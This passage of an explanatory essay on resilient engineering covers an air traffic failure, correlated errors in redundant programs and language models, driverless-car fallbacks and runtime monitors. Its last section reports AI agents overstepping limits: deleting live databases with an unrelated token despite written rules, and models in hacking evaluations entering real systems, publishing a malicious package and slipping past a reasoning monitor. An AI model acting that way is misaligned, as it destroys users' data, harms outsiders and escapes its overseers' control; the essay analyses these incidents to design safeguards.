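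The program now had a flight plan in which the aircraft left Britain before arriving there. It stopped, as designed, so that controllers wouldn't receive corrupt data. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 an hour in a busy period. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

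The review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, so failing closed did protect the aircraft. But the program rejected every plan when it only needed to reject one. Staff already corrected by hand the few plans it rejected on a normal day, and they could have corrected this one too. NATS has since added a filter that catches such plans before they reach the program.

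The failure required an unusual combination of waypoints, which no tester was likely to try. But testers could have found the problem with a much simpler test, by making the main system produce its most serious error, for any reason, and watching what the backup did with the same input. The payment service needs this test too, because a payment with a malformed address that crashes one copy of the fraud check will also crash the next. The service should set aside any payment that was in progress during a crash instead of passing it to another copy.

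NATS called in a more senior engineer 34 minutes after the failure, but the system couldn't readily verify the engineer's password, according to Newswav's *Engineer’s password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024). A drill in which the on-call engineer logged in from home while the flight planning system was down might well have revealed the password problem.

### Different programs and different models

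A designer can try to avoid shared defects by having separate teams write the two programs. In *N-version programming*, several teams work from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority result. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals came from a threatening missile. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked program.

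Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But they failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. With independent failures, the chance of even one such input in the whole experiment would have been less than one in a billion, even at the worst failure rates that fit these results. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests that the programs failed together because people who work separately still find the same things difficult.

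The programmers were students working on a single problem, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Knight and Leveson describe the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* as a test of one aspect of the method, the independence of failures. Different programs can still be useful, especially where the system has a safe state. Their 1986 paper describes a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. This is dangerous only if both programs make the same mistake at the same time, whereas two copies of one program would make every mistake together.

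Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them again. But models make similar mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

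A company that has one model review another's code can measure how much their errors overlap by giving both models 1,000 changes that it knows to be faulty. If each model misses 50 and their errors are independent, they should have two or three misses in common. If they have 20 in common, the second model catches only 60 percent of what the first misses, instead of the 95 percent that its own score suggests. In that case, a test written by someone who knows how a refund is supposed to work may add more protection than a third model would.

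### Do protections cause accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose processes leave no time to intervene. A safety device is one more part, so it can add to these interactions. Perrow discusses the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The metal was part of a lining that engineers had added late in the project as a safety measure.

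Kroll and colleagues repeat Perrow's warning that engineers multiply the small failure probabilities of several components, get a tiny number and then ignore the risk. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can make a system less reliable, because it adds components that can fail.

Workday had an outage in November 2026 when programs at its recovery site wrote to the live databases. The site exists to keep the service available after a disaster, and the company was only checking weekly maintenance there. Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026) quotes Workday's notice that it was taking one group of customers' live systems out of service. Employees of thousands of businesses lost access, according to *Outage at HR platform Workday locks millions of employees out* (Moon, 2026). The system went down at about 5:15 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, and Workday said it had restored service by 11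 the next morning.

Accounts differ on whether the outage affected one data centre or two. Hochstein couldn't find a public report from Workday, so it is unclear why the recovery site could reach the live databases. Since the maintenance was weekly, similar work had presumably gone well many times before. But without a recovery site, Workday wouldn't have had this outage.

Hochstein expects more such cases. He says the subsystems that companies add for reliability are one of the unavoidable sources of complexity in cloud software. In 2017 he conjectured that once a system is fairly reliable, most of its major incidents involve either a person's attempt to fix a minor problem or unexpected behaviour in a subsystem meant to improve reliability. Several outages in earlier sections fit this pattern. CrowdStrike's program was meant to stop attacks, Cloudflare made its December change to help protect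 customers from a new flaw, and Microsoft's gateway spread its failure by moving traffic away from broken servers.

These cases don't show that protections do more harm than good, because a protection that works leaves no outage to report. Suppose a service has 1,000 faults a year that would each cause an outage. Its protections stop 997 of them and cause two outages of their own. The service then has five outages a year, 40 percent of them caused by protections, but it would have 1,000 without protections.

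Air travel suggests that added protections can do far more good than harm. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Airliners gained many warning systems and backups in that time, but engines and crew training also improved, so the protections can't account for the whole decline. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that added protections generally make complex systems more dangerous.

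Some protections can cause more downtime than they prevent. Suppose a payment service's main database breaks down twice a year for four hours each time. An automatic switch to a standby cuts each interruption to five minutes. But if it switches by mistake while the main database is still working, both databases accept payments and staff need six hours to reconcile the records. With one mistaken switch a year, the service loses a little over six hours instead of eight. With two, it loses more than 12 and would be better off without the automatic switch. The engineers therefore have to test that the system doesn't switch when it shouldn't, for instance when the network is briefly slow. They should also log every time a protection acts and whether it was right to, since otherwise they can't know whether it reduces downtime overall.

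Protections also differ in how much complexity they add. An automatic switch can act at the wrong moment, whereas a refund ceiling only blocks refunds above a limit, and removing a permission reduces the number of possible interactions in the system. Staged releases and delayed deletion give people time to intervene, which they lack in the systems Perrow considers dangerous. Kroll and colleagues prefer to remove a hazard where possible, because then nobody has to control it. A designer who follows Perrow's reasoning should start with limits, removals and delays, and add automatic recovery only where people would be too slow.

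### What a reviewer should ask to see

Whoever decides whether a system is ready, such as an auditor, a regulator or a large customer, could start with a requirement from aviation. European and US rules for large airliners require that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure. A manufacturer can't meet the second condition by showing that the single failure is very unlikely. Under the official guidance, designers should also look for single events that could damage several redundant systems at once.

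For the payment service, the reviewer could set a maximum tolerable loss, say $1 million, and ask how much any one wrong command, faulty file, broken machine or stolen credential could cost. The refund ceilings pass this test. The payout key fails it if a thief who copies the key can empty the account, even if the company expects that to happen rarely. The company then has to split the authority between two keys or have the bank enforce a limit.

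The reviewer should also ask for a written argument that links each claim about the system to evidence. Engineers call this a *safety case* or an *assurance case*, and it is common in British defence, rail and nuclear work. Part of one for the payment service might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund command pays out more than $20,000 | Results of the daily $30,000 test command | The test goes through the clerks' screen and never reaches the payout program |
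| The service can work without the fraud check | The written prediction and result of the latest live trial | The trial ran at 4 a.m. or on an older version |
| The standby survives what stops the main system | A list of everything the two share, and a trial with an input that crashes one | Both run the same program |
| Staff can restore the database within 20 hours | The log of the last full restore | The person who wrote the instructions did it |
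| Engineers can get in when logins are down | Times and failures from the last drill | Only the experts took part |

The third column is there because people who write such arguments usually want them to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, and had missed the dangers that destroyed it. A reviewer should therefore ask someone outside the project to look for ways in which each claim could be false.

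Parts of this are becoming law in the European Union. The Cyber Resilience Act requires hardware and software products sold there to protect their essential functions even after an incident, and their design must limit the damage an incident can do. Manufacturers must also test their products' security regularly. They have had to report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act regulates products, so a payment company's own service would mostly come under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Since January 2025, that law has required financial firms to test the systems behind their important functions, in most cases at least once a year.

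The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use the systems, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The payment service's fraud check would probably not be subject to these duties, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

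The phrase "as resilient as possible" doesn't specify how many failures are too many, or whether a backup running the same program counts. Technical standards may settle some of these questions. Until they do, a company can defend its choices much more easily if it has written down its predictions, trial results and reasons for its limits than if it can only point to a backup it has never used.

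## Vehicles and aircraft that act by themselves

A moving machine often can't stop safely when something may be wrong, whereas a payment company that doubts its backup can refuse payments until morning and let customers use cash. A driverless car that stops in a car park harms nobody, but if it stops in the middle lane of a motorway, a lorry may run into it. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a small drone can hover only until its battery runs out.

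No single state is safe for an autonomous vehicle or aircraft in every situation, so the designer has to choose a fallback for each one and make sure the machine can still reach it. A car that has lost its steering, for example, cannot pull onto the hard shoulder.

Engineers who build automated cars call the target state a *minimal risk condition*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". The wording has become more modest. BSI, the British standards body, first defined the condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is "minimised", then within six months changed this to a stopped condition that reduces the risk (*Minimal risk condition*, 2020). Drafts of the new UN rules replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to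 GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The newer wording is more accurate because a damaged car can only go to the best place it can still reach.

### What the rules require

The European regulation covers fully automated vehicles on fixed routes, in defined areas and in car parks. The original 2022 version, which the Commission has since amended, requires a vehicle to move to a minimal risk condition when a failure prevents it from driving or when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was built for, for example in heavy snow. The vehicle must slow down at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, warn passengers and other road users, and stop in the "safest possible place" given the traffic and the road. It may set off again only after a human operator or its own checks confirm that the cause has gone.

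In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two regulations because countries belong to two different treaties. Under one treaty, Regulation No. 185 takes effect unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). A forum official told AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that he expects it to enter into force in January 2027. Under the other treaty, to which the United States belongs, each country decides how much of a parallel text to bring into its own law. A country that can't adopt the text is expected to give its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

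The new rules specify when a car must fall back to a mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which the car comes to a full stop with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway first, or drive to the nearest parking space. Some of these options are much more dangerous than others, and the manufacturer has to justify its choice. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* regulation reports that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on tests with a pass mark.

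That is probably the right approach for a machine with no universal safe state, because no fixed test could cover every road. But it makes the standard hard to apply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported adopting the rules but objected that nobody can yet measure whether a car drives "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

A more worrying gap is that regulators may not learn when a car stops somewhere dangerous. *ADS* (2026), a paper from the engineers' association SAE, pointed out in April that the draft required no report when a car reached its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and that it didn't define an unsafe place. The records would have to include a car that fails to stop, but might omit one that stops on a blind bend. If this gap remains when the rules take effect, manufacturers should report such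 stops anyway. Otherwise regulators could see a low failure rate and miss the fallback's most dangerous fault.

### A simple controller in reserve

Modern driving software uses large neural networks, which nobody can fully verify. Lui Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a way to use such software safely. In his design, named Simplex, a complex controller normally drives while a simple one, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, stands by. A monitor watches the machine and switches to the simple controller while the machine can still recover. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, says the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one. Engineers now call the general method *runtime assurance*.

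The monitor lets the car carry out a command from the complex controller, even a poor one, if the simple controller could still bring the car to safety afterwards. This is easier to check than whether the command is correct. A program can check that a list is in alphabetical order before using it, but often nobody can say whether a slight turn to the left is correct.

Purdue University slides on Sha's article give the Boeing 777 as an example. Its flight control software has a sophisticated new primary controller and an older secondary one based on the 747's. The older controller presumably flies the aircraft less well, but engineers know it much better.

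Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The simple controller can only brake in a straight line. It needs 0.5 seconds to take effect and then slows the car at 5 m/s². With speed v, delay t and braking a, the car needs a distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 400 / 10 = 50 metres.

The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller before the gap falls below 50 metres, because below that distance the vehicle will hit the lorry even if the simple controller works perfectly.

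The real threshold has to be larger, because the monitor checks the gap only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and a fault makes the complex controller accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s by the next check. It would then need 51.4 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch at about 53.4 metres.

The threshold also depends on the road and on how gently the car is meant to stop:

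| Situation | Speed | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| Same road, at the European limit for a normal fallback | 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| Slippery road | 20 m/s | 2.5 m/s² | 90 m |
| Motorway, at the European limit | 36 m/s | 4 m/s² | 180 m |

If the monitor assumes a dry road and the road is slippery, it switches at 50 metres and the car hits the lorry at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Worn brakes have the same effect. The proof that the simple controller can recover applies only under the conditions engineers assumed in the calculation, so the monitor has to measure grip and braking while the car is moving, or assume the worst case.

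Always assuming the worst causes false alarms, which matter because sudden braking is dangerous too. If the monitor kept 90 metres from a car ahead that was also moving at 20 m/s, other drivers would constantly cut in and trigger it. The gap can be much shorter when the car ahead is moving, because that car also needs room to stop. If it can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it travels at least 25 metres before stopping, and on a dry road the car behind needs a gap of only 25 metres. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 drove 250 kilometres a day and made one needless emergency stop every 10,000 kilometres, the fleet would make 75 such stops a day.

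The best evidence that the method works comes from the US Air Force's F-16 fighters. Since 2014, many of them have carried a system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls it upright and pulls it up. The complex controller in this case is the pilot, who may have passed out in a hard turn. The designers made the system act only at the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with low flying. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

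Avoiding the ground in an F-16 is easier than avoiding other vehicles in a car, though, because mountains don't move and the aircraft carries a map of them. A car's monitor first has to detect a lorry, and if it relies on the same camera as the driving software, glare can make both miss it (a common-cause failure). *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, notes that monitoring during operation suffers from a lack of "ground truth", meaning an independent record of what is there. A separate radar that only measures distances would help. It can't tell a lorry from a bridge, but the calculation needs only the gap, the speed and the tyres' grip.

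### Assumptions that failed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. The pilots corrected the tail more than 20 times, but MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

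Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault as a runaway tail motor and switch the motor off. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without simulating the sensor failure that caused the movement. The test pilots therefore didn't have to deal with the other alarms that the failed sensor set off at the same time in the accidents.

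MCAS limited how far it could move the tail in one go, but it could start again after each correction. This is like a payment service that limits each refund command but not the hourly total. The revised version compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but switching MCAS off is enough because the aircraft can fly safely without it.

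On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had mistaken a frontal impact for a side impact. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a scrape along the door, but the designers had assumed that the software would identify the type of collision correctly, and the response was harmful when it didn't. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed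 the software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

The first draft of the global rules goes further. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, it requires a car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", such as a police officer. The Alliance objects that help may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States. This objection has some force when the car is on fire or has stopped on a railway crossing. But in most places, a car that blocks a lane for half an hour does far less harm than one that moves with a person underneath, where its cameras may not see her. The car should stay put by default, with a short list of exceptions that the designer has written in advance.

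On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at dead traffic lights, and some stood in the middle of junctions while other drivers swerved around them.

Waymo's cars could handle a dark traffic signal by treating it as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that they sometimes also asked a person for confirmation, a precaution from the early days of the service. During a large power outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and the burst of requests caused a backlog. The precaution had worked in smaller outages because few cars needed help at once.

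Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute from cars and normally receive 10. If an outage raises the number to 40, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are stopped, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes for an answer. The stopped cars also block junctions, which slows cars that could have driven on.

Waymo told its cars to park, brought them back to their depots in waves and paused the service. It then began giving them information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but the outage information can be wrong or late. The company's account doesn't include how many cars got stuck or for how long. The cars also need a rule for when nobody answers, such as pulling over to the nearest kerb after 30 seconds if the way is clear. In October 2026 Britain suggested that the UN group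 consider requirements for this case, in a paper on remote support that GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

**The Airbus A320 recall.** On 30 October 2025, the nose of a JetBlue A320 suddenly dropped on a flight from Mexico to New Jersey. The pilots diverted to Florida, and at least 15 people went to hospital. On 28 November, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on, and that about 6,000 aircraft might need a repair. In an emergency order, the European regulator traced the possible fault to one version of a computer that moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft.

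Aircraft computers have always had to cope with particles that flip stored bits. The designers appear to have assumed that the newer software would catch a corrupted value before it reached the elevators. Although an aircraft can't stop in flight, a fleet can stay on the ground until it is repaired, and the regulator ordered the repair before each aircraft's next passenger flight. Most aircraft needed only a return to the previous software version, which took a few hours, but some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 left to repair.

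The recall also shows the danger of large fleets. *Science of Safe AI* notes that a fleet whose vehicles all make the same unsafe choice because of one software fault does more harm than one bad driver. Airbus had thousands of copies of the same weakness in service before one of them caused injuries. A company with 3,000 driverless cars should therefore release each software update in stages.

### The person as the fallback

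When designers can't find a safe automatic response, they often hand control to a person. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is a poor plan. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator is out of practice when she takes over, because the automatic system does the routine work that would have kept her skilled. She also lacks a clear sense of what is happening, because she hasn't been in control. And the system may have hidden a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer could.

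Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also doubted that people can watch for rare faults for long. Attention to a display where almost nothing happens falls off within about half an hour.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 fits her description closely. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected because the readings disagreed. The aircraft was flying level and could have continued that way. But the pilots had not been trained to handle that fault at high altitude, and one of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The speed readings became reliable again within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, with 228 people on board.

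A driver has much less time than those pilots. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from an automated car and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. At 20 m/s, the car covers 54 metres in that time, more than the 50 metres it needs to brake to a stop by itself.

The slowest drivers matter most, and an average doesn't show how long they take. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control from the automation when nothing was urgent. At 20 m/s, the slowest would have travelled 514 metres in that time. Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became steady. A car on a motorway at 36 m/s covers well over a kilometre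 in that time.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where people can't get hurt and know they are in an experiment on automated driving. Fear might make real drivers react faster, but a participant who expects a request to take over within the next twenty minutes is probably more alert than a commuter who hasn't had one for a year. The figures are good enough to rule out relying on a person to handle anything that happens within a few seconds, but they don't rule out relying on one who gets a minute's warning of roadworks.

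UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways, already reflects some of this. The car normally has to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety council proposed stricter handovers for the new rules. Under the proposal, the car would switch off any film it was showing as soon as the handover began. It would keep control until the driver had taken over, give it up gradually, and take it back if the driver's steering became unsafe. If the driver wasn't ready in time, the car would fall back to a mitigated risk condition.

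These proposals treat the driver as one more part that can fail, as a resilient design should. They also imply that the car needs its own fallback, even if the driver has promised to stay attentive. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) similarly recommends that every automated driving feature, with or without a human fallback, aim to stop in a safe place when it leaves the conditions it was designed for.

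### Judging a robot by how it recovers

Designers often compare a robot with a person by counting how often each gets a task right the first time. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that this leaves out most of what makes people reliable, because people notice their mistakes and put them right. If a person fails at a task 5 percent of the time, and 5 percent of her attempts to recover also fail, she ends up failing only

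0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent

of the time. A robot that gets 98 percent right but can't recover would look better in a test of accuracy and do eight times worse at the job.

Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin use the example of nuclear clean-up robots that sort radioactive waste inside a sealed cabinet called a glovebox. Nobody knows exactly what a canister holds until someone opens it, and the windows are often small or clouded, so the robot will make mistakes however well engineers train it. If a noisy motor makes its arm drift out of position, a small correction is enough, but if the motor has failed, more corrections won't help and someone has to repair it. The robot therefore has to identify the cause before it tries again. It also has to report the error to its operators, but not so often that they stop reading the reports.

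The paper is a statement of position without an experiment, and 0.25 percent is the best case. It assumes that the robot notices every error. If it notices four in five and recovers from 95 percent of those, it fails at

0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.95) = 1.2 percent

of its tasks. The calculation also assumes that whatever caused the error doesn't spoil the recovery. If a clouded window made the robot miss an object, it may well miss it again, and if only half of its recoveries succeed, the failure rate rises to 3 percent. That is worse than the more accurate robot's 2 percent.

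Some errors can't be undone. A robot that grips a sharp object badly can tear its protective sleeve or break the seal of the glovebox, and letting go of the object repairs neither. A car likewise can't undo hitting someone. Accuracy matters most for these errors. For a dropped tool or a wrong turn, improving recovery is often easier than improving accuracy.

A test of recovery has to start after something has gone wrong. For a glovebox robot, the tester can put an object in the wrong bin, cover half the camera or loosen a joint, then record how often and how quickly the robot detects the problem and whether it makes it worse. For a driverless car, the tester can start with a dummy already under the front bumper. If an engineer had run that test on Cruise's software with the impact sensors reporting a side collision, the engineer would have seen the car try to drive away.

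## AI agents that act on real systems

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. For example, a developer might ask an agent to repair a faulty sales report. A surrounding program, the *harness*, passes the request to the model, which returns a command, such as one to open a file. The harness runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses the next command. This can continue for hundreds of steps. The agent usually has the developer's access rights, so it can damage nearly anything the developer could.

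Agents also make mistakes, and quickly. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person who took ten seconds to notice and stop it would lose more than 4,000 files.

Agents also make some human mistakes more dangerous. A password in a forgotten file may do no harm for years because no colleague has a reason to open it, but an agent that needs a password may search every file on the machine.

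### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's live database, which was hosted by a company called Railway. According to the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Claude Opus 4.6, then the flagship model of the AI company Anthropic.

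The agent was doing routine work in a test copy of the service when it found that a credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk at Railway. The deletion required an access token, a long password used by programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete live data. The agent sent one delete request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. This erased the live database and the backups stored with it.

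On Saturday morning, people came to collect their cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When a customer deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a program's delete request took effect at once. The token gave access to the whole account, the widest of Railway's four access levels. Crane had written that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the right choice obvious.

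Both may be partly right. A token limited to the test copy would have prevented this deletion. But Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only at the level meant for outside apps, so a token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete its data.

The two accounts also differ on the backups, partly because Crane wrote his before Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days later. Railway says PocketOS got all its data back, but customers also need to be able to find their backups when data is lost.

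Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those that programs request, and also delays deleting the backups. It also promised to make each token's scope clearer. Tom's Hardware reports that both companies were working on better tools.

The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken. This list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any action afterwards. But the case shows that a written rule can fail to stop a command.

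### A live database in the wrong setting

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) describes a second deletion, on 28 July 2026. The details come from one Reddit user, a developer who had given an agent running Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project. The agent used Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. Prisma planned changes using a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that it wiped at the start of each run. The agent entered the live database's address in the setting for the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

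Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the project lost user accounts, reviews and nearly 130 catalogue entries, most of which the developer could recover. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma's makers in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, confirms that the tool wiped the shadow database without prompting for confirmation.

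The command at PocketOS contained the word "delete". In the July incident, the agent ran a command for comparing two versions of a database, and the deletion was a side effect. Many people, and any filter that looked for dangerous words, would have let the July command through.

The problem probably occurs with more than one company's models. In *Critical Bug Report*, also one person's account, a user of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro describes losing a whole database while an agent was trying to fix a login problem.

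### Test machines with an open connection

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with exercises in which a model breaks into an imaginary company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which models had entered real organisations' systems during these tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

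Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, engineers had also given a company in one test a name they believed was fictional, but it matched a real web domain. The match would have been harmless on a sealed network.

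In the worst case for uninvolved outsiders, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Irregular puts such cases at fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one. The organisations that Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

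Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all four incidents. But the isolation failed because of one wrong setting, and Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on this single layer of protection.

A small program could have provided a simple, independent barrier by trying to reach an outside address before each run and canceling the run if it connected. It would have caught the wrong setting regardless of who made the mistake or what the model inferred. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every test.

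Anthropic has also added a live monitor that can block an action before it runs. In retrospective tests, the company found that its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, missed the malicious package because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. This is a common-cause failure, because the monitor relied on the program it was checking for information about the situation. A monitor that watches network traffic for outside addresses doesn't have this weakness.

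Even the wording of an instruction can make it more or less resilient to human error. Anthropic now recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves the connection open by mistake, the first wording still applies, while the second becomes false and implies that anything the model can reach must be part of the exercise.

### Credentials and workspaces

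Suppose the team running the payment service wants an agent to repair the service's sales report. The designer should start with the agent's credentials, since they determine the most damage it can do. For this task, a token that can only read the test database and expires after an hour is enough. This is the ordinary principle of least privilege, but it matters more for an agent because an agent may try every credential it finds.

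A token with narrow permissions gives little protection if the agent can also reach one with broader permissions, so the agent's workspace should contain no other credentials. If the agent needs an outside service, a separate program can hold the key and add it to permitted requests, so that the agent never has access to it.

The workspace also has to keep the agent away from everything else on the machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of the 207 that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42 percent reached outside the project the agent was working on. A sandbox that blocks access to other folders could contain many of these.

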